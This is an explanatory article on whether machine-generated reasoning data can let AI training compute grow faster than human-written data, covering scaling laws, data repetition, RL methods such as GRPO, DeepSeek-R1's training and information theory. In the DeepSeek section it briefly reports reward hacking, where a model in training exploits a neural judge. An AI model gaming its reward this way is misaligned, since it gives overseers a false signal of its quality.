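# Can synthetic reasoning data let AI training compute grow faster than human-provided data?

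## Why human-written data could limit the growth of AI training

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and repeatedly predicts the next token, a unit a little shorter than a word (ten English tokens make about eight words). Each error shifts the parameters slightly. The pretraining loss measures how inaccurate these predictions are, so lower is better. In reasoning training, which comes afterwards, the model works step by step through problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes the kinds of steps that led to correct results more likely.

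All of this takes compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Human writing grows far more slowly. Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive from which most training sets start, holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Even if every added page were new, the archive would grow by only 12 to 20 percent a year. AI also writes many of the new pages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites an analysis by the company Graphite, which estimates that AI has produced more than half of newly published online articles since January 2025. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes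 web data as growing linearly while compute grows exponentially.

Up to 2022, developers used extra compute mostly to train larger models, with little change in the amount of text. If they could still do that, the limited supply of human-written text would matter little.

### The compute-optimal rule

Pretraining compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on fewer tokens. Early advice was to use extra compute mostly for larger models, with 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens for a tenfold increase in compute. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing (530 billion) differed greatly in size, yet each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

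Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a bad bargain. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and one of their three methods was to fit the loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little training text. Minimising L while holding 6ND equal to the compute budget C gives an optimal N that grows as C^a and an optimal D that grows as C^b, with a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β). Since the estimates of α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half. Across the three methods, a ranged from 0.46 to 0.50 and b from 0.50 to 0.54. Parameters and tokens should therefore each grow roughly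 as the square root of compute, so four times the compute calls for a model twice as large and twice as much text, at a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues divided Gopher's compute budget differently, training a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. They acknowledge that this is only one comparison at large scale, but the field adopted the rule. This also made text a scarce input. By their extrapolation, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens.

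If training compute quadruples every year, the rule implies that the amount of training data doubles every year. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that leading models used about 15 trillion tokens in early 2025. At that growth rate, the training set would reach 240 trillion tokens after four years and pass 300 trillion, a common estimate of all usable public text, about four months later. Starting from 36 trillion tokens instead would bring that date forward by only about fifteen months.

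This is an illustration, and developers often depart from the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve millions of users also cares what the model costs to run, so it picks a smaller model and trains it on far more text than the rule prescribes, which is called overtraining. *Common Corpus* (2025) cites the extreme case of Alibaba's smallest Qwen 3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 3,000 times what the rule prescribes for that size. Overtraining therefore increases the demand for text.

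### How much text there is

The most widely quoted estimate first appeared in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The numbers now in use come from the paper's 2024 revision, including the well-known figure of 300 trillion, which is not a count of distinct words on the web.

"Will we run out of data?" estimates the amount of text on the web by multiplying the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the plain text on an average page (7,000 bytes) and the number of tokens per byte (one for every four bytes). All of these inputs are uncertain, especially the size of the index, and simulating that uncertainty gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of that text is junk. Based on filtering experiments, the paper judges that a developer could use 10 to 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates,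 without losing much performance, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. It then adjusts this upwards, by a factor of at most five, because a model can benefit from training on the same text more than once. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion already includes repetition, so adjusting it for repetition again would be double counting.

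Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training text by averaging two estimates. One extends the historical growth of training sets, which was 2.4-fold a year across some 80 language models. The other derives token counts from projected compute and the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They assumed that the web grows by 0 to 10 percent a year. In their median projection, demand meets supply in 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. At the compute-optimal ratio, the text available then would support a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest run that Epoch AI lists (Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26). If training compute grows fivefold a year, it will increase a hundredfold in just under three years.

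Developers would exhaust the stock of human-written data sooner if they overtrained their models, using more tokens per parameter than is optimal. At five times the optimal ratio, they would run out in 2027, and at a hundred times, they would have run out in 2025. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about ten times the optimal ratio.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Adding this text would give only about another year and a half before training datasets outgrow the supply of human text, and they doubted that any company could legally collect it all in one place. Hiring people to write new text does not scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

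Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a much lower estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries. They put the high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and added that training sets were already approaching this limit. The thirtyfold gap comes mostly from different definitions of good text. Villalobos and colleagues also estimated about 10 trillion in 2022, when they defined "high-quality" text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated material, which multiplied their estimate by five, and that models tolerate repetition, which multiplied it by another two to five. The Safety Report's figure matches the 2022 estimate and probably uses the same definition. It is already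 too low as a limit on what developers will use, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens.

No newer estimate has clearly replaced the later one. In 2026, Stanford HAI still relied on the 2026–2032 range, alongside public claims by leading researchers that good human text has already run out, which they call "peak data". Both could be true if the best text runs short well before the usable text does. Caputo noted early in 2025 that companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, even though they were using only about a twentieth of the estimated stock.

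### Reading the same text again

The easiest way to use more compute on a fixed supply of text is to repeat it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, repeating the data from zero to 1,500 times. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

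Their fitted law replaces the token count D with an effective count,

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* a constant that they estimated at about 15. Put in some numbers. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, so almost nothing is lost. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5. Forty-one passes are worth 15, and no number of passes is ever worth more than 16. The compute bill, meanwhile, keeps growing in proportion to the passes.

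The newest estimates of the value of repeated text are lower. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each run on repeated text with one run that read the same text once and another that read an equal amount of fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens then fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300. Larger models also tolerated fewer passes over the same text. In a sweep with the supply fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. This makes repetition less useful in a data shortage, because growing compute normally means growing models.

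Chai and Xiong concluded that when the amount of distinct text is fixed, extra compute eventually makes the model worse. For half a billion distinct tokens, their fit predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, more compute raises the loss however it is used. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw this damage, but only at much higher compute. With 100 million distinct tokens, their best results came at 20 to 60 times the usual parameters and passes, which took about 7,000 times the compute. They suspected that better regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training text) would prevent the harm.

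*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that better training techniques can get more out of the same data. With a regularised recipe, loss kept falling as the models grew. Combining this recipe with ensembles, in which several separately trained models pool their predictions, gave a loss from 200 million training tokens that the ordinary recipe would need about five times as much data to match. The point where repeating data stops helping therefore depends partly on technique, though these models are all small. Even with the best recipe, loss approaches a floor. A better recipe gives a one-time increase in the effective data supply, while compute keeps multiplying every year.

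Making the model larger without adding text also has limited benefit. In the Hoffmann formula, if the amount of text D stays fixed and the model size N grows without limit, the loss approaches E + B/D^β. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, the largest possible gain from enlarging the model equals the gain from about two more orders of magnitude of compute with unlimited text. At the current pace, compute grows by that much in, again, a little under three years.

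### The decoupling claim

The remaining option is to spend compute on machine-generated data. A model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass a verifier, which is any automatic grader, such as a proof checker, a set of program tests or an answer key. Ten thousand problems would fit on a bookshelf, but a thousand attempts at each, with ten thousand tokens per attempt, would produce 100 billion model-written tokens.

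If synthetic reasoning data works well enough, it will lead to decoupling, where more compute keeps raising capability although human-provided data grows much more slowly. Caputo used "decoupling" for a related but weaker condition, in which capability gains no longer depend on larger pretraining runs. Reasoning systems could meet that condition and still need people to write more problems and graders every year.

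Researchers who think training compute can outgrow human-provided data have tended to limit their claims to certain fields. Villalobos and colleagues expected a mix of synthetic data (material that a model or program generates), other kinds of data and more efficient learning to overcome the shortage, but noted that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. At the start of 2025, cautious experts still thought synthetic data could ease the bottleneck dramatically, though the evidence was mixed. A year later, Bengio and colleagues distinguished more clearly between fields. They wrote that models can propose solutions, check them and train on the results in mathematics, programming and formal reasoning. They warned of model collapse, in which errors compound as models train on the output of earlier models, in fields where checking is hard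 or impossible, such as creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses. They called the idea of training separate verifier models for such fields "largely theoretical".

Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace missing human text in pretraining, but it found growing evidence that synthetic data helps in later stages of training, including RL.

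Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the fullest recent argument that data will slow AI progress without stopping it. Even so, it accepts that limited data already reduces the gains from scaling pretraining, and that progress in 2025 kept its pace because RL and other new techniques made up the difference. It also separates three kinds of shortage: too little data of a familiar kind (quantity), data that shows too little skill (quality), and skills that appear nowhere in the data (coverage). Generating more problems like the existing ones addresses quantity. Coverage is harder, since Forethought judges that what models learn through RL still transfers only partly to other tasks, and companies still pay experts to record demonstrations and build training environments. The argument rests largely on a forecast that future AI systems will invent learning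 methods that need far less data.

Much of the disagreement is about whether gains are limited to tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, and how much human work those checks depend on.

### Turning the claim into a test

A company can always use more training compute without more human data by having a model generate more text, so the question is whether the extra compute improves capability. The cleanest test holds the human input fixed, raises compute, and measures capability on problems that the model has not trained on. Capability may level off, as it does with repeated text. It may keep rising, but by less for each tenfold increase in compute than it did when human data grew too. In that case compute is only partly decoupled from human data, and the difference between the two slopes measures the lost improvement. Compute growth is free of the human-data limit only if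 capability keeps rising about as steeply as it did when human data also grew, over several orders of magnitude of compute.

Researchers can seldom make this comparison with released models, because developers increase compute, buy more human work and improve their methods all at once. They can make it in controlled experiments, provided they count all of the human input, much of which is easy to miss. For example, exercises that a strong model writes for a weaker one depend on human input, because the strong model learned to write them from trillions of tokens of human text.

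Human input comes in four forms: the text from which the model first learns language and basic mathematics, problems that someone had to devise and state clearly, worked solutions that show the steps, and checkers that score the answers. In a school exercise, the checker is the answer key. Elsewhere it may be a test suite, a proof checker or a whole simulated environment with scoring rules. These forms can substitute for one another, so claims of "no human data" need checking. For instance, a method that does without worked solutions relies more heavily on the answer key, and if the key is wrong, the model learns the mistake.

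## How a model is trained on problems and solutions made by machines

Developers produce machine-made reasoning data in a loop. The developer gives the model a problem and lets it try several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and rollouts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A verifier grades every rollout, usually as right or wrong. The training program then adjusts the model to make text like the successful attempts more likely, and the loop repeats with the next problem.

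The loop needs a problem, a way to grade the answer, and a model that already succeeds sometimes. It doesn't need worked solutions, because the model writes its own. The pass rate, which is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts, determines how much the model can learn from a problem.

### Keeping the correct solutions

The simplest update discards the wrong solutions and fine-tunes the model on the rest, using ordinary next-token training on a small set of text. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They showed it about ten questions with worked reasoning and had it write reasoning for thousands of others. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and had the improved model answer the questions again to produce the next training set. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice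 questions about everyday life, the trained model scored 72.5 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. People had still written the 9,741 training questions and their answers.

The method stalled once the model stopped solving new problems, since a failed problem adds nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the correct answer and asking for reasoning that led to it. This sped up learning, but it may also let in bad reasoning. When Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried such hints in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, they got many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, which can't be detected by checking solutions against an answer key.

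Singh and colleagues applied the same idea, without the hints, at a larger scale to Google's PaLM 2 models and named the method ReST-EM. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 to each of 2,342 programming tasks. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data, then fine-tuned the original model on these solutions and repeated the process. Accuracy on unseen mathematics problems rose by about six percentage points.

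Two of their comparisons matter for the supply of human data. On about 5,000 questions with one solution each, the model learned more from its own solutions than from human ones, perhaps because its own were closer to how it already wrote. Three rounds of the loop gave 41.9 percent on the mathematics test, while a single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3 percent, so letting the improved model write the next batch helped.

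After the first round, accuracy on new problems barely changed even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising, and the second round made the model worse at programming. Singh and colleagues suspected that the model was overfitting to a small set of problems. Their method removed the need for human solutions but still required human problems and a way to grade the model's solutions.

### Learning from mistakes as well

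Reinforcement learning also uses the wrong attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for the model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each attempt gets a reward r, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The program then computes an advantage for each attempt:

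A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the update.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. With other pass rates the numbers come out like this:

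| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

A rare success or a rare failure has a strong effect on training. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, however much compute the attempts used.

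The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so the good steps in a long solution with one fatal mistake get the same negative number as the bad step. Good steps score better than bad ones only on average, over many attempts. GRPO also caps how much a single update can change the probability of any token. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows a side effect of this cap. With the usual cap of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, so unusual ideas become more likely only slowly, while common ones quickly dominate. The attempts then become nearly identical. Raising the upper cap to 28 percent kept them more varied.

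### What went into DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built two models this way. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions. A program checked mathematical answers against a key and ran submitted code on test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for marking its reasoning off from its answer. Each training step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts each, so 10,400 steps covered about 333,000 questions, counting repeats, and 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

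R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made a second model, R1, in four steps:

1. It collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for staying in one language.
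3. It sampled many solutions from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also covered helpfulness and safety.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same competition, barely above R1-Zero. The extra human work went mostly into readability and general usefulness.

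So what did people supply? The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, with plenty of mathematics and code among them. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which makes even this starting point partly machine-made. The reasoning problems came to about 80,000: 26,000 from mathematics exams and competitions, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of which programs had generated. Nearly all came with an answer key or tests. (DeepSeek says that R1-Zero's run went through its questions 1.6 times. That would imply about 208,000 questions. On the published count of 80,000, each one came up about four times.)

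Some of the graders also relied on human work. DeepSeek had a model write test cases for about 7,700 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public. DeepSeek then used correct human submissions to remove faulty tests, and incorrect human submissions to find the tests that caught errors.

DeepSeek also chose problems that it could grade reliably, so it left out mathematical proofs, which it could not easily check. It avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning because a model in training can find answers that such a judge overrates, which is called reward hacking. It had to use one to judge helpfulness, but did so only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps because longer training with that judge led to reward hacking.

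### Why the problems must get harder

As a model learns from a problem, its pass rate on that problem rises, and once the rate reaches 1 the model has nothing left to learn from it. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tracked 1,495 primary-school word problems through one training run, during which the mean pass rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Of the 270 problems that the model at first solved about half the time, only 56 were still in that middle range at the end.

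Most existing problems are already too easy to be of much use in training strong models. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 problems from open mathematics collections and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b attempt each one eight times. The model solved more than four fifths of them every time, failed every time on 6 percent, and had mixed results on only 12 percent. In a smaller test, training on the 862 problems with mixed results worked better than training on the full sample of 6,922 they came from. The number of problems is therefore a poor measure of how much training they can support.

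Developers respond by filtering. The *DAPO* recipe drops every problem whose attempts all got the same grade and draws new ones until the batch is full. Adding this step raised its AIME score from 42 to 50 percent, the largest gain from any single change. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a coarser method for a small reasoning model. Between training stages, the model's developers retested their problems on the current version and removed the easiest. They also observed that grading errors do more damage late in training, when the model solves nearly everything. A wrong answer key or an incomplete set of tests can then produce most of the remaining differences in reward, which stalls learning.

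Filtering can discard hard problems that the model could have learned from. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 8 attempts will contain no success 92 percent of the time, and the filter will discard the problem. With 64 attempts, the chance of no success falls to 53 percent, so *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives hard problems more attempts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that even when a hard problem survives, filtering strengthens the penalty on wrong attempts far more than the reward for the rare right one, so the model mostly learns which answers to avoid.

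Harder problems help only up to a point. Li and colleagues found that moving from problems with middling pass rates to ones the model solved 25 to 50 percent of the time raised test accuracy from 64.5 to 65.9 percent, but moving on to ones it solved 12.5 to 37.5 percent of the time lowered accuracy to 64.1 percent. These differences are small and come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though their direction was the same in all three runs. Gaps in difficulty can also slow learning. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that models learning to multiply long numbers improved steadily when trained on a smooth range of lengths, because skill on shorter numbers made longer ones learnable. When the training problems had only a few widely spaced lengths, the models took a long time to learn the harder ones and sometimes never did.

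To keep training a model, a developer therefore needs new problems slightly harder than those the model can reliably solve, and that level of difficulty changes with every round of training.

### Where the compute goes

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and only these active parameters count towards the compute estimate. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six, as in pretraining. The total is 8 × 37 billion, or about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

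If a model generates 16 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each time it visits a problem, each visit produces 160,000 tokens and uses about 4.7 × 10^16 FLOP. A quarter of that compute goes to generating the rollouts and three quarters to training on them. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the largest run that Epoch AI lists, would be enough for about two billion visits. These would produce some 340 trillion tokens, more than the estimated stock of usable human text.

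R1-Zero's run made about 333,000 visits to problems, so this would be about 6,000 times as many. If they were spread evenly over R1's 80,000 reasoning problems, each problem would be visited 26,000 times, and the model would have learned all it could from nearly all of them long before that.

A developer can use more compute in this loop in four ways: adding new problems, generating more rollouts per visit, allowing longer rollouts, or revisiting the same problems. The last three need no new problems, and each helps for a while. More rollouts turn up rare successes. Longer rollouts let the model finish. When Lu and colleagues raised the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens on a harder subset of their collection, the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved fell from 33 to 11 percent. DeepSeek saw a jump in accuracy when it doubled R1-Zero's limit late in training. Repeated visits help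 until the pass rate reaches 1 or, as with ReST-EM, the model begins to overfit.

If all three quantities are raised at once, to 64 rollouts per attempt at a problem, 50,000 tokens per rollout and ten visits to each problem, training on 80,000 problems would use about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than one percent of 10^26. Using the larger budget at the same settings would take over ten million problems, all at the right difficulty. A model with more active parameters would need fewer problems, but the order of magnitude would be hard to change. People will not write ten million competition problems, so machines must generate the problems too.

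The model can also easily use compute in this loop without learning anything. If only 12 percent of problems give mixed results, as in Lu and colleagues' collection, the model must attempt about eight problems to find one worth an update. Writing attempts takes a quarter of the compute of a normal visit, so each useful visit takes about 2.8 times as much compute as a normal one.

### Where machine-made problems come from

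**Templates and programs** are the oldest source. A person writes code that fills in random values and computes the answer, as Zelikman and colleagues did to produce 50,000 addition problems. DeepSeek used programs to make some of its logic puzzles. The supply is endless, and the grading is as reliable as the code. But a person must design each type of problem, and all problems of one type require much the same reasoning, so once a model masters a type, more problems of that type are useless.

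**Rewritten human problems** start from something a person wrote. Sometimes the change only makes a problem easier to grade. *DAPO* took problems from the web whose answers were awkward expressions such as (a + √b)/c, and had a language model change the question to ask for a + b + c, a whole number that a program can check. MagicBeanStalk goes much further. A strong model splits a hard problem into simpler parts, and the method tests whether seeing those parts solved helps a weaker model with the original. The strong model then writes new, harder versions of the simplest parts and combines them step by step into new full problems. The method keeps only those that the model being trained solves some of the time. In finance, this turned 340 expert-curated questions into over 14,000. The method still needs human problems with known answers to start from, and the answers to the new problems come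 from the strong model.

**Questions mined from text** come from documents that people wrote for other reasons. DeepSeek took 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each had a bug report, the faulty code, and tests that a correct fix must pass. People supply the document, which often contains the problem, the solution and a way to check it. Mining gets more training out of each document, but the supply of documents grows only as fast as people write them.

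In **generated environments**, a model replaces the programmer who writes the code for generating and checking problems. In *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote small programs that could each generate problems at five levels of difficulty, put them into words and check the answers. One program generates problems about finding the path with the smallest total across a grid of numbers, and computes the true minimum itself. About 100 topic keywords yielded 418 environments that passed the quality checks, and He and colleagues drew 16,000 problems from them. The checks removed any environment whose problems did not become harder at higher levels.

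The direct human input was very small. It consisted of instructions, keywords that people added by hand, and keywords that Claude drew from sample problems in two reasoning benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, Big-Bench Hard, was also used to test the trained model, so the choice of topics was not fully independent of the evaluation. The indirect human input, through Claude's training, was far larger.

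In **self-play**, the model being trained, or a copy of it, invents the problems or acts as the opponent. Unlike the fixed collections, self-play can adjust the difficulty as the model improves. People still supply the rules of the game or the program that judges the result, and for a language model they also supply the pretraining text.

As methods move from templates to self-play, people write fewer individual problems, and training depends more on the graders and on the models that write the problems. This counts as freedom from human data only if the same graders and models can keep producing useful problems as the learner improves.

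### Learning from a teacher

These methods differ from distillation, in which one model trains on the output of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used distillation to fine-tune six smaller models on its set of 800,000 examples. Distillation takes little compute and works well. Singh and colleagues found that a smaller PaLM 2 model did better when trained on a larger one's solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions. But the larger model already had the ability that the smaller one gained, and the company with the strongest model has no better model to copy. A small model's gains from distillation therefore do not show that the most advanced models can keep improving without more human data.

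A teacher model's solutions are not always better training material than a model's own. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model solve the same school problems by different strategies, such as working backwards, and kept correct solutions. These were more varied than solutions from a much larger model, QwQ-32B, and gave better results after further training. The method still relied on people, who had written the problems, the answers and four worked examples of each strategy, and on a separately trained model, which chose which of the correct solutions to keep.

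Many recent systems combine learning from the model's own attempts with help from a teacher. In both MagicBeanStalk and RESYN, the model learns from its own graded attempts at problems written by stronger models. This is a looser form of help than providing solutions to copy. A program that checks answers can grade solutions to problems that its author could not solve by reasoning in words, just as people can check a completed Sudoku that they could not have solved. He et al. found that their model gained more from such programs than from answers that Claude had worked out itself. If a model can write reliable checkers for problems it cannot solve, it could in principle write them for its own training.

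## What theory says a model can learn from its own output

A language model computes its output from its parameters, a prompt and some random numbers. The only information these contain about the world is what the model learned in training and what the prompt supplies. This suggests that training on such output teaches nothing new, and information theory has a theorem to that effect, the data processing inequality. Whether the theorem rules out training compute growing faster than human-provided data depends on what the model is supposed to learn and what else enters the training loop.

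### The data processing inequality

Let W be some facts about the world, X the text that people have written about them, and Y anything that a machine computes from X. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the inequality as

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Suppose W is the result of a coin toss and X is the report of a witness who is right 90 percent of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the toss. A program can rephrase the report a thousand times and train a network on the results, but the thousand versions together still carry at most 0.53 bits. Solutions that a model samples from itself are in the same position. Randomness in the sampling doesn't help, because the random numbers have no connection to W.

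The theorem is correct, but it has two limits that leave room for a model to learn from its own output. It covers only what a machine computes from X alone, so any other input to the loop can add new information. Under the theorem, information also counts as present even if extracting it would take longer than the age of the universe.

### New information from the verifier

When a verifier selects which attempts to keep, the training set depends on the verifier as well as on the model. The verifier contains information from people, such as the answers in an answer key or the intended software behavior specified in a test suite. The kept solutions can therefore hold more information about W than the model did, with the extra information coming from the verifier.

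A model can learn new facts about the world from its own verified output only if the verifier has its own access to those facts. For example, if the training text doesn't settle the melting point of a new alloy, a model can use more compute to guess more values, but identifying the right one still requires a measurement or a table compiled from measurements.

In mathematics, a proof checker's verdicts are informative to a model that can't predict them. A proof checker is a short program that applies fixed rules, so a reader with unlimited compute could predict every verdict, and by the usual measures of information the verdicts add nothing beyond the rules. Explaining their value to the model requires a theory in which compute is limited.

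### New information from computation

Finzi and colleagues offer such a theory. One of their motivating cases is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit into a small program, but the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Because the rules determine all of this in principle, it counts as almost no information under classical information theory.

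Their alternative measure starts from a time limit T. Among all programs P that run within the limit, they pick the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the expected number of bits needed to encode whatever the program fails to predict. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this much compute could extract. The remaining bits look like noise to that learner.

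Computation can increase both the noise and the structure in data. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast program can predict, which adds a lot of noise but almost no structure. Other programs do add structure. Finzi and colleagues showed the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so each rule is a table with eight entries. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned everything there was to learn under rule 15, which makes simple repeating patterns. They made no progress under rule 30, while under rule 54 their loss kept falling as compute grew. The human input was equally tiny in all three cases, so a model can learn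 a great deal or nothing from machine-made data, and the size of the program that generates the data isn't enough to predict which.

Finzi and colleagues advise choosing transformations that are hard to reverse. For example, a program can quickly multiply two large primes, but recovering them from the product is very hard. Applying such a transformation to a known input therefore creates a hard problem whose answer is already known.

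Rearranging human data can also help. Another experiment compared models trained on records of human chess games, with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict, because the model had to infer the moves that led to it, but it also forced the model to learn more structure. After further training on new tasks, the two models did equally well at chess puzzles, but the position-first model was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage in a given position.

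Epiplexity is not specific to any task, and much of what a model learns from rule 54 may be useless elsewhere. In the epiplexity analysis, the structure a model can extract from a fixed dataset also plateaus as compute grows, at a level that depends on the dataset's size. Further compute therefore has to go into making new data.

This reply mostly holds in mathematics. The axioms and rules determine whether a proof is correct, so X already contains all the information about W and the inequality imposes no limit. The model is limited instead by how long it can search. Training on verified proofs stores the results of earlier searches, so the model can start the next one further along. But the axioms don't determine which theorems are interesting or which problems people want solved.

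A model can learn much less from its own output when the subject is facts about the world. If one document gives a novelist's year of birth and another gives her age when her first book came out, a model can work out the year of publication and train on it. No amount of computation will supply a date that the documents don't jointly imply. Programming is a mixed case, because a program's behaviour follows from its code but what its users wanted does not.

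### Why unfiltered output makes models worse

The inequality allows a model's output to carry as much information as its training data. In practice it carries less, and the loss builds up if models keep learning from each other. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied chains in which each model learns from data the previous one produced, and called the outcome model collapse. Early in a chain, the models lose rare material. Later, their output becomes narrow and bears little resemblance to the original data.

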